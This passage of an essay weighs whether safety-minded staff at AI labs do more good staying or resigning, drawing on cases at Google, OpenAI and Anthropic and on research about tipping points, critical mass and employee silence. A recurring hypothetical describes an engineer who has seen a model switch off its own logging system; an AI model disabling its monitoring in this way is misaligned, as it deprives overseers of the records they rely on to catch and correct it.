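The most common reply to Ellen was that somebody else would take the job. One commenter expected the replacement to be less skilled and less concerned about safety. The safety-washing would continue, only a little less effectively, and the lab would have one fewer person persuading colleagues that AI is dangerous. The commenter thought losing that person mattered because people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs. Brookings is more optimistic and thinks replacements often have similar ideas to the people who resigned.

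Ellen answered that this treats a collective choice as an individual one. A single refusal changes little, but if everyone who worries about AI refused to work at the labs, and organisations like 80,000 Hours stopped recommending jobs there, the public would learn that the experts did not trust these companies. Ellen would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people fill the jobs. The argument depends on many people refusing together, so it is less useful to a researcher who has to decide this week without knowing what others will do.

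A threat to resign is also most powerful when the employee is hardest to replace, which is when her leaving would do the most damage to safety. If the lab can easily find someone just as good and just as worried, her departure does little damage, but the lab has no reason to fear it.

The same commenter thought a worried person might do more good in a job that makes models more capable, because she would see more of what the lab was building and colleagues couldn't dismiss her as the safety person. This matches the earlier point about an ally on the launch team. On Rogero's view, however, the job has a serious drawback, since she would spend most of her week speeding up the thing she fears.

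Obsolete's *End of an Era* points out that public criticism from someone who leaves puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages other safety-minded people from applying. Discouraging them does no harm if the company's leaders are immovable, because the recruits wouldn't have changed anything, but it could do real harm if the leaders can still change their minds. The person leaving has to guess which is true, usually just after losing an argument with those leaders.

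### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru threatened to leave Google in late 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. She and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, and with several co-authors they had written about the harms of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. Google refused and ended her employment immediately. It said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired.

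Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had left out too much relevant research. Nearly 2,700 Google employees, about 2 per cent of its parent company's 135,000 employees, signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its rules by moving confidential files outside the company.

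The protest led to an apology and some changes to procedure, but neither researcher got her job back. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had made some staff doubt their place at Google, and promised to review what had happened. The company put the team's work under a new executive, Marian Croak, and promised to change how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures. The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers than it would have had if Google had approved it.

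### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got its 20 per cent. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI had four years to keep it, so after ten months it could have argued that there was still time. The 20 per cent also applied only to the compute the company had secured by July 2023. If its supply grew tenfold over the four years, the team's share would be 2 per cent of the new total.

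The two leaders gave very different accounts of why they left. Hetzner (2024) reports that Sutskever praised OpenAI's leaders and said he was confident that it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He didn't mention a disagreement, but outsiders reasonably inferred one because he had voted to remove Altman six months earlier and, according to Obsolete, had never returned to the office. Leike at first announced only that he had resigned. Two days later he said that the company had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

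Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company did not bring back the team, though Goldman reports that some of the remaining members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. The same month, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, which at first only made recommendations. The resignations may have helped bring it about, but the company had other reasons to want such a committee after the crisis of 2023, and the committee gained the power to halt a release only later.

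One change from that spring is easier to trace to a departure. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's restrictive exit agreement and told a journalist about it, and after a public outcry the company stopped using such agreements. The agreements were a specific practice that was hard to defend in public and easy to give up, while giving a safety team a fifth of the company's computers would have been a much larger concession.

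### From 30 people to 16

Kokotajlo told Goldman that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. Co-founder John Schulman was among those who had left. Kokotajlo could not give everyone's reasons, but he suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. He described people "individually giving up", without coordination. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

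Losing 14 of 30 people is a 47 per cent drop. Meanwhile, according to Obsolete, the company grew from 770 employees at the time of the board crisis to 1,700 in October 2024. These dates don't quite match Kokotajlo's, so the table below is only approximate. It separates the effect of the departures from the effect of growth, and shows how often a random group of ten employees would have included long-term safety staff.

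| Long-term safety staff | Share of company | At least one in a group of ten | At least two in a group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 770 (before) | 3.9% | 33% | 5.4% |
| 16 of 770 (departures only) | 2.1% | 19% | 1.7% |
| 30 of 1,700 (growth only) | 1.8% | 16% | 1.2% |
| 16 of 1,700 (both) | 0.9% | 9% | 0.4% |

Growth diluted the safety staff slightly more than the resignations did. Even if nobody had left, OpenAI would have needed about 66 such people by October to keep their share at 3.9 per cent. Their number only halved, but the chance of finding two in the same group fell about fifteenfold. That drop may have been more serious than the fall in numbers, because a second dissenter helps the first so much to hold out. Safety staff worked in teams and were not scattered at random, and other employees may have shared their concerns, so the true figures could be much better or worse.

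These departures could not have pushed the group below a company-wide threshold of 15, 20 or 30 per cent, because it was already far below all three. Departures can push a larger minority below a threshold. Suppose half of the invented lab's 300 objectors resign and the lab replaces them with people who have no such worries. Objectors fall from 30 to 15 per cent of the staff, and the chance that a random launch group of ten includes at least three of them falls from 62 per cent to about 18 per cent. Colleagues who used to treat the remaining 150 as individuals may now treat them as tokens, even though the 150 haven't changed their behaviour.

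Someone who believes presence is enough could find the same figures less alarming. Sixteen people are still more than the ten Shlegeris imagined doing useful work inside a careless lab. But his ten have to be capable and well placed. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality leave first, and OpenAI had lost both leaders of its main team for this work.

Hiring can make up for departures only if people still want to join. A team that loses half its members and hires eight people every year will settle at 16, because eight leave and eight arrive. If public resignations deter half of those recruits, leaving four a year, the team will shrink to eight. Nobody has measured how strongly resignations deter applicants, and a lab could respond by offering more money.

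OpenAI's reorganisations scattered some of the people who stayed. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after six years. Fortune (2024) reports that the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team and that most of its staff were to be "distributed among other teams". This could be an improvement if presence is enough, since it might place worried people closer to decisions, but on the critical-mass view it weakens dissent by leaving each sceptic isolated.

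Brundage said that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that OpenAI had offered to support his work. He also said he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what the company needed to do. Obsolete quotes an observer who concluded from this that executives and the board weren't listening, and it suggests that OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business affected the timing of his departure, but Brundage said neither of these things.

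He was arranging to move some of his projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Sixteen months later, OpenAI disbanded that team too, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). An employee who had stayed to continue the work would then have had to move it to a third team.

### Resignations in 2026

People also resigned from AI labs in the week of the news about the Mission Alignment team. Axios reports that one researcher left Anthropic, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and another left OpenAI over ethical concerns. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes the people leaving that week as researchers whose job was to build safety guardrails. They left by choice, and the two Axios mentions worked at different companies, so neither lab lost a large group at once.

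Axios also notes that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without great harm, and that the companies admitted the risks. Such a company can easily agree with a general warning, because its executives can say that AI is dangerous and that this is why careful people should build it. They would find it harder to answer a demand to postpone a specific model until it passes a specific test.

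David Robinson was more specific when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied the company's major launches, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then fixing the problems that appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as models become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster.

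OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. This answers some of Robinson's complaints, but not his main one, which was about how quickly the company moved from one launch to the next.

In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra. Constantin attributes the decision to the model failing the company's own safety tests. If so, the people who designed and ran the tests had more to do with the delay than Robinson did by resigning. He may have influenced such decisions for years while he worked there, and outsiders would have had little chance to notice.

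He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he wrote made him one of its longest-serving employees. When he left, the company lost his memory of how earlier launches had gone wrong, which a new recruit can't supply. Around the same time, it fired three other safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Its safety staff therefore shrank through firings as well as voluntary departures.

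### Leaving to build a competitor

An earlier departure had much larger consequences than any of these. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark and several other colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. OpenAI publicly wished them well. Obsolete relays reports that they tried to push Altman out over safety concerns before leaving, which Anthropic officially disputes. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to go and pursue your own.

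The founders could write the rules of their own company, which no objector at OpenAI could do. They published the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic also gave people who resigned from OpenAI somewhere to do the same research, and Leike and Schulman went there. This probably made leaving OpenAI easier, for better or worse.

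However, the new lab became another competitor in the race. According to CA23, Anthropic is now racing as fast as it can towards the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to spend its lead on alignment research when it gets there, but that lead will probably be less than a month. If so, being ahead would do little for safety, and the pressure on other labs to keep up would already have done its harm.

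Shaya Zarkesh came to a similar conclusion from inside the company. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on reinforcement learning, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned around the end of August 2026. That November, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he explained that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. The company had at first been unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

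Zarkesh thinks good intentions helped cause this drift. If staff believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead starts to look altruistic, and so do the compromises that requires. They also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it. This is close to Rogero's theory of absorption, but Zarkesh is describing people who had already left one lab to escape such pressures.

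In his letter, he also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, which included delaying the training of its next model and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Amodei announced measures to slow down within days of the letter's publication, but a company would normally need longer than that to plan them, so Zarkesh probably didn't cause them. Amodei calls his strategy of improving the industry from the frontier a "race to the top". Zarkesh doubts that a company can lead by example after alienating the people it hopes to influence.

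He mainly asked the labs to trust each other enough to agree on how to slow down. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, adds that he wanted Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more, and his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company. He had once described Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind", but hadn't realised while working there that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies.

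Zarkesh says he saw the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he left. He had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and the doubts that had made him resign grew stronger. Those conversations may have corrected a bias. But someone who has given up a job at Anthropic also has a reason to believe that leaving was right, just as his former colleagues have a reason to believe that they should stay.

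## Whether there is a threshold

Resignations can push a lab's objectors below a critical mass only if one exists. The two best-known figures for it are 10 per cent, from a mathematical model, and 25 per cent, from an online game about naming a face. Both trace back to an earlier, simpler idea that many people will act only after enough others have.

### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

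If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The riot ends with one person, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

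Groups with the same average opinion can therefore act or not act, depending on how widely their opinions vary. Granovetter also modeled a crowd whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, then widened the curve while keeping the average fixed. The number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2. A wider curve includes more people who will riot alone or after only a few others have started, and at some point there are enough of them to set off the rest.

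Granovetter also used strikes as an example, and an open letter at a lab works in much the same way. Suppose 300 employees of the invented lab think the model is unsafe, and each would sign a letter if enough others had. If ten will sign at once but the rest are waiting for at least 20 names, the letter stops at ten, and an executive who sees it may conclude that only ten people are concerned. Another lab with the same results in an anonymous survey could end up with 300 signatures.

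It also matters who has signed. Granovetter considered a person who would join a riot once half the crowd had, in a crowd of 100 where 48 already had. She knows 20 people there, 15 of whom have joined, and she gives friends twice the weight of strangers. With that weighting, she counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so she joins. An engineer might likewise sign after seeing five names from her own team, but not after seeing 20 from an office she has never visited.

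This model has tipping points, but they don't occur at a fixed percentage. To predict one, a lab's objectors would have to know how many others must object before each colleague would join them, and the colleagues may not know that themselves.

### Why one model tips at 10 per cent

In these models, a committed minority is a group who hold one position and never switch. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues asked how large such a group must be to win over everyone else. In their model, each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker states one opinion to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both keep it and drop the other. If not, the listener adds it and becomes undecided. Everyone starts with B except the committed minority, who hold A throughout.

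The committed people keep turning supporters of B into undecided ones. While the committed are few, an undecided person usually hears B next and goes back to it. With a committed minority of 5 per cent, the model's equations settle with about 89 per cent of the population still holding only B and fewer than 1 per cent fully converted to A.

A larger committed minority leaves more people undecided between A and B. Undecided people say A half the time, which helps to unsettle B's supporters, and when two of them talk to each other, they are as likely to settle on A as on B. There are also fewer firm supporters of B left to win them back. Until the committed share reaches about 9.8 per cent, gains and losses can still balance, with at least 65 per cent of people holding only B. Above that share, the only stable outcome is for everyone to hold A, so support for B falls from 65 per cent to zero.

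A minority below the tipping point can still win through a lucky run of conversations, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. Above the tipping point, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the population's size, so doubling a large population adds a small, fixed amount of time. In a launch group of ten, lucky runs are much more common, and the tipping point is less sharp.

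The figure is low partly because people in this model change their minds easily: hearing an opinion once is enough to make someone undecided. Xie and colleagues say the model suits situations where people have little to lose by switching, or switch without deliberating. Neither describes an executive who gives up three weeks of revenue. The model also has nobody committed to B, whereas a lab may have plenty of people who will never agree to a delay. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, reports tipping points between 10 and 40 per cent when commitment varies more from person to person.

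### One more person saying "Mary"

Centola, Becker and colleagues looked for a tipping point among real people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 participants online for ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both partners typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was.

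Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates then switched to a different name and used it until the end. In five of the groups, they made up less than 25 per cent of the total, and on average only 6 per cent of the other people were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent. Between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted the new name where the confederates' share was 25 to 27 per cent, and all of them did where it was 31 per cent. In one pair of groups, the new name failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

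This is good evidence that a critical mass can exist, because the researchers set the size of the minority. The exact threshold is less clear, because the largest minority that failed was 21 per cent, the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, and there were only ten groups.

The figure is higher than 10 per cent because one conversation doesn't unsettle people so easily. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the game, people use whichever name they have met most often in about their last 12 encounters. If 10 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance that it fills more than half of those 12 is roughly 1 in 20,000. At 21 per cent the chance is about 1 in 190, and at 25 per cent it is about 1 in 70. Someone who meets the new name that often switches to it for a while and passes it on, which makes others more likely to switch too. In large simulated populations, this is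 enough for the new name to take over at about 24 per cent.

In the model, a minority can tip the group with a little over 10 per cent of its members if people remember only their last four encounters, but needs 40 per cent if they remember 100. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) also finds that longer memories raise the share a minority needs. By this logic, an engineer who has seen many launches go well would be harder to persuade than a new recruit.

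The size of the minority needed also depends on people's preferences. In the model, a minority of less than 10 per cent can bring about the change if people like the new name twice as much as the old one. If they like the old one twice as much, a minority can still succeed but has to be larger. Centola and colleagues write that 25 per cent "is not expected to be a universal value". Most of a lab's managers would dislike a delayed launch from the start, so the objectors are probably closer to the case where the minority has to be larger.

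Even if the invented lab has enough objectors to succeed eventually, six weeks may also be too short for the conversations they need. The trials lasted 45 rounds on average. In simulations with 1,000 people, even a committed half of the population had not converted everyone else after 20 rounds.

### What it costs to go first

Nobody in the naming game had a reason to prefer one name. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members came to want a change but could lose money by starting it. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, randomly matched pairs chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue. Then, at random times, individual participants started to earn more from green, until nearly everyone did, and all of them knew this was happening.

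Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, and the penalty for choosing a colour was higher when more of the group had chosen the other one. The first people to try green therefore paid the most. Andreoni and colleagues calculated the share of the group that had to choose green before someone would gain by switching even if they expected to have no influence on others. This tipping threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*, where *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty. The threshold is 43 per cent when *b* is 14 per cent of *p*, and 30 per cent when *b* is 40 per cent of *p*.

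The researchers ran six groups under each of nine sets of conditions.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
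| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that the share choosing green never exceeded 20 per cent in the baseline groups, even though by the end nearly everyone would have been better off if they had all switched to green. Making the change more valuable or lowering the penalty for deviating solved the problem in 11 of 12 groups.

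The model correctly predicted the result in 23 of the 24 groups in the table's first four rows. It also predicted that groups would rarely change if the tipping threshold was above about 35 per cent, because too few people would be willing to go first. The tipping threshold is the share of people who must change before changing is worthwhile, so the prediction doesn't mean that a minority of 35 per cent is enough to change the group.

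When participants could set the penalties, they made them too high. People who still preferred blue punished those who left it. Later, people who would have gained from a switch to green also chose high penalties, apparently to avoid losses during a messy transition, and they were especially likely to do so after losing money. Similarly, before a launch, colleagues who privately agree with an objector may still want her to stop because the argument is making work unpleasant for everyone.

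Five of the six groups switched after the poll, even though it changed nobody's payments. Participants already knew roughly how preferences were shifting, so the poll probably worked by giving them a moment when they could expect others to switch. Rewards for leaders were less effective. They produced early movers in all six groups, but in three groups too few others followed, much like the second crowd in Granovetter's square. Faster news discouraged people from trying to switch, because they soon saw that most others were still choosing blue.

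The people who went first tended to be more comfortable with risk and less fond of conforming. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. This suggests that a lab can make dissent less risky as an alternative to hiring more dissenters. If the share of open objectors needed in a company of 1,000 fell from 43 to 30 per cent, 130 fewer people would have to take the risk.

### From 2 per cent to 67 per cent

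Later experiments have made a single figure look less plausible. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, ran a similar game online around the 2020 American election. Each group was all Republicans or all Democrats, and its members earned money by making the same choice as their partners. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payments for some members so that they did better with the other.

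When the two options were the symbols @ and #, the change spread well beyond the people whose payments had changed. On average, it went 69 per cent of the way to the largest spread possible. For other groups, the researchers kept the payments the same but replaced the symbols with pictures of Trump and Biden, each looking triumphant. The spread disappeared, as some people switched and others refused, and the groups remained in costly disagreement until the end.

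The labels had no practical consequences, so the result gives safety staff another reason to avoid looking like representatives of a movement. But party loyalty around a presidential election is an unusually strong identity, and opinions about AI may divide a lab much less sharply.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming game with AI agents, usually 24 at a time, which chose between two letters. The agents ran on four language models that are now old. Each model's agents tended to converge on one letter more than the other, even when a single agent with no memory of earlier rounds had no preference. To overturn an existing convention, committed agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In one case, the group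 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

Ashery and colleagues don't treat these agents as stand-ins for people, so the percentages can't be applied directly to employees. But they show how far a tipping point can move while the rules of the game stay almost the same. Dissenters may need only a few people to move a group in a direction it already leans, but a majority to move it the other way.

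Average tipping points hide a lot of variation. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) collected 86 results from 13 papers and found an average tipping point of about 25 per cent, with most between 10 and 43 per cent. But the average covers only the 59 results in which a minority view went on to win a majority. Some of the results in which it never did also showed a burst of growth at around 25 per cent. Even among the successful cases from experiments and observation, only 36 per cent had tipped by the time the new behaviour reached a quarter of the population. Everall and colleagues conclude that a universal critical mass is not guaranteed, and describe their sample as small.

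Other surveys of the field find a similar spread. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports that published estimates range from 3.5 to 40 per cent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts typical values at 20 to 30 per cent, but adds that these values depend on how people are connected and how they think. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), the required share ranges from a small minority to almost half the population, depending on the model's settings.

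In most of these models, people meet in pairs, but labs make many decisions in meetings. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, modelled people talking in groups and found that a very small minority could succeed if people were fairly reluctant to change their views. A likely reason for this counterintuitive result is that reluctance also makes it harder for the majority to win back people who have begun to doubt. The effect of group size was complicated, so the model doesn't yield a simple rule for how large a launch meeting should be.

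### What carries over to a lab

The people in the naming game wanted to agree with each other and didn't care which name they chose. A launch is different, because an executive who comes to agree with the objectors still has to accept the losses a delay causes. Some habits at a lab are closer to the game. Engineers may mention failed tests in launch meetings mainly because others do, or keep quiet about them for the same reason. A committed minority could plausibly change such a habit, and the change might affect later launches. Tipping experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people voice and acknowledge concerns than about whether a lab delays a model.

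None of the experiments included a boss. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* contrasts social norms, which shift with people's sense of what is appropriate, with formal institutions and rules imposed from above. The decision to launch a model falls mostly in the second category, so the executive could still release it even if a quarter of the staff persuaded all the others to object.

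We can add the executive to Granovetter's model as one more person with a threshold. If she would delay the launch once 200 of the 1,000 employees had signed a letter, the lab has a tipping point at 20 per cent, though that would change if someone else took her job. If no number of signatures would change her mind, the lab has no tipping point for this decision. Andreoni's result about costs still applies to the staff, because the first people to sign take a risk even when a superior makes the final decision. It probably applies more strongly, since the executive can also affect their careers.

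The confederates in the naming game never gave up or left. Real objectors do both, so a lab's number of objectors overstates its committed minority. If only a third of the invented lab's 300 objectors would keep objecting after the executive said no, the committed share is 10 per cent rather than 30. Resignations would reduce it further. In groups where the confederates failed, the few people who had switched names eventually went back to the old one. Colleagues whom an objector has half persuaded may also return to their old view once the objector leaves.

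The figures of 10 and 25 per cent therefore don't transfer to a lab. Granovetter's argument transfers much better, because it requires only that some people are more or less willing to speak depending on how many others have spoken. Objectors at a lab can use it without knowing any percentage, by looking for where support stalls and asking what the next few people are waiting for.

### Two seats out of seven

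Numbers can also matter without any threshold. Suppose 10 per cent of a lab's staff are concerned about safety, and the lab draws a seven-person review group from its staff at random. A useful target is at least two concerned members, since having a single ally makes it much easier to hold out against a group. The chance that none of the seven is concerned is 0.9⁷, or 47.8 per cent. The chance that exactly one is concerned is 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or 37.2 per cent, because that person could hold any of the seven seats. That leaves about a 15 per cent chance of two or more.

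If 25 per cent of staff are concerned, the same calculation gives a 13.3 per cent chance (0.75⁷) of no concerned people and a 31.1 per cent chance (7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶) of exactly one. The chance of at least two is about 56 per cent.

| Share of staff concerned | Chance of at least two in a group of seven |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 28% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 84% |

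The chance of having two worried people in the same room rises smoothly with the share of people who are concerned, with no jump at 10 or 25 per cent. But when that share grows two and a half times, from 10 to 25 per cent, the chance grows nearly fourfold. Someone who saw that safety concerns rarely got anywhere at the first lab and often did at the second might think the second had passed a critical mass, when two worried people were just more likely to be in the same room there.

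Chance also makes similar labs look different. Granovetter used a calculation of this kind to explain why one city might have a riot while another with the same mix of people had none. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, 37 per cent of them will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14 per cent will contain one person willing to start but nobody willing to go second, so more than half of the crowds will produce at most one rioter. Two labs whose staff hold the same mix of opinions could likewise treat the same faulty logs differently because of who happened to be on the review group.

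Labs don't draw review groups at random, however, and how they choose members can easily matter more than how many of their staff are concerned. Suppose 25 per cent of one lab's staff are concerned, but each is only half as likely as a colleague to get a seat. The chance of at least two concerned members in a group of seven falls from 56 to about 26 per cent. If only 10 per cent of another lab's staff are concerned, but each is twice as likely as a colleague to be chosen, the chance rises from 15 to about 37 per cent.

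## Why employees who share a concern stay silent

Two worried engineers on the same review group can support each other only if one of them speaks first, and each may be waiting for the other. Most experiments on dissent don't test whether someone will speak first, because the researchers instruct confederates to dissent. Employees have to choose whether to speak, and research on ordinary workplaces suggests that many of them keep their concerns to themselves.

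### Is it safe, and will it do any good?

An employee with a concern has to judge whether speaking up is safe and whether it is useful. In 2007 James Detert and Ethan Burris studied how managers at a casual restaurant chain affect these judgements. According to Psych Safety's guide to the research, *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, they surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager's behaviour, how safe they felt and whether they spoke up. They then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas, partly because they felt safer. The link was strongest among the best performers, whose concerns a company presumably most needs to hear. But a survey can't rule out that the influence runs the other way, since people who speak up and get a hearing are likely to describe their manager as open.

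An employee's view of whether it is safe to object can differ from her view of whether objecting would change anything. At a tolerant lab, an engineer may feel safe but see no point in objecting because the executive has already announced the launch date. An engineer at another lab may be sure that the executive would have faulty logs repaired if he knew about them, but fear retaliation from her own manager. Stronger protection against retaliation would help only the second engineer.

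Burris (2012), in *The risks and rewards of speaking up*, compared how managers respond to challenging voice, which tries to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice, which defends them. The restaurant field study used data from 281 store managers and their supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Two experiments followed. Managers rated people who challenged them as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. Perceptions of loyalty and threat helped explain both results. The experiments matter because weak performers might complain more, which would produce the same pattern in the field study.

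Challenging a manager is therefore riskier and less useful than supporting one. An objector can sometimes reduce the penalty by presenting a request as support for something the manager already wants. The engineer could say, truthfully, that faulty logs might force the company to withdraw the model a month after launch. But the manager will soon realize that she is asking for a three-week delay.

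### Rules that nobody wrote down

Some people stay silent even under a manager who would welcome their concern. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Interviews at a large corporation showed that employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and surveys then tested how common the underlying beliefs were elsewhere.

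Employees who share a concern may stay silent because of five beliefs about speaking up. They assume that a boss identifies with existing projects and will take criticism of those projects personally. They think they need solid data or a solution before they raise a problem. They also think that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up will damage their careers. In the research, these beliefs helped explain silence beyond the effect of other known causes.

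The engineer with the faulty logs would have trouble following all of these rules. Her manager may have approved the logging system. She has seen the model switch it off a few times but can't yet say why, and she has no fix to propose. If she posts her results in a shared channel, she may embarrass her manager, and if she takes them to the review body, she goes over her manager's head. The rule about solid data is especially hard to follow in safety work, because the most useful warnings come before anyone can prove that a model is dangerous.

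People who follow these rules aren't necessarily afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's remark that silence can come from "a sense of inappropriateness" instead. An anonymous hotline does little for someone who stays silent only because reporting a colleague's project seems like bad manners.

Even a good relationship with a superior may not help employees speak up. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) found that employees on good terms with their leader sent the leader fewer warnings about threats, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Only people of higher rank, or those with a strong focus on preventing problems at work, were likely to prioritize such warnings. Employees on good terms with a leader may send fewer warnings because they don't want to spoil the friendship with bad news. If something similar happens at labs, an objector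 who has spent two years winning an executive's trust may become reluctant to use that trust to raise a concern.

### The mistaken belief that one is alone

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view one does not privately hold because of social pressure. It gives other people false evidence about their colleagues' views, whereas silence leaves their estimates unchanged. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, someone deciding what to say in public considers the outcome she wants, how others will treat her, and the discomfort of misrepresenting herself. One person's statement rarely changes the outcome in a large group, so the choice depends mostly on the other two.

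Suppose ten people attend a launch meeting and four of them have doubts. The chair asks each person in turn, and all ten say they are happy to proceed. Each doubter has heard nine colleagues endorse the launch, although three of them share her doubts. She leaves more convinced that she is the only one with doubts, and she will find it harder to object next time. Psychologists call this mistake about what others privately think pluralistic ignorance. It can persist without threats, because each doubter misleads the other three by trying to fit in.

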